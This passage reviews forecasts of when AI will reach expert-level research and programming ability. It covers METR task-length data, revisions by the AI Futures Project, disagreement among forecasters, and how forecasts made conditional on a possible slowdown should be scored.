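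Naam also points to data on real work inside AI companies. At Google, AI models succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Task lengths estimated from general capability scores are 33 to 41 times as long. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. But the AI Futures Project's new forecast relies mainly on how fast research is speeding up, so short task times alone don't refute it.

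Even people who expect fast progress disagree about 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year not far below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the AI companies had already described how fast their research was going.

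AI forecasts have been changing quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after he had moved his dates later during 2025. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is sensible, but such large changes within a year suggest that these dates are more uncertain than a single date implies.

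Different definitions and information explain only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. When they wrote, prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, between the panel's dates and the AI Futures Project's.

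The conditions also affect how to score these forecasts later. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development in 2027, a missed date that year won't count against Lifland and colleagues. Getting an unconditional probability also requires estimating the chance of a slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of one large enough to prevent Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, for example, their 35–65% becomes about 25–46%.
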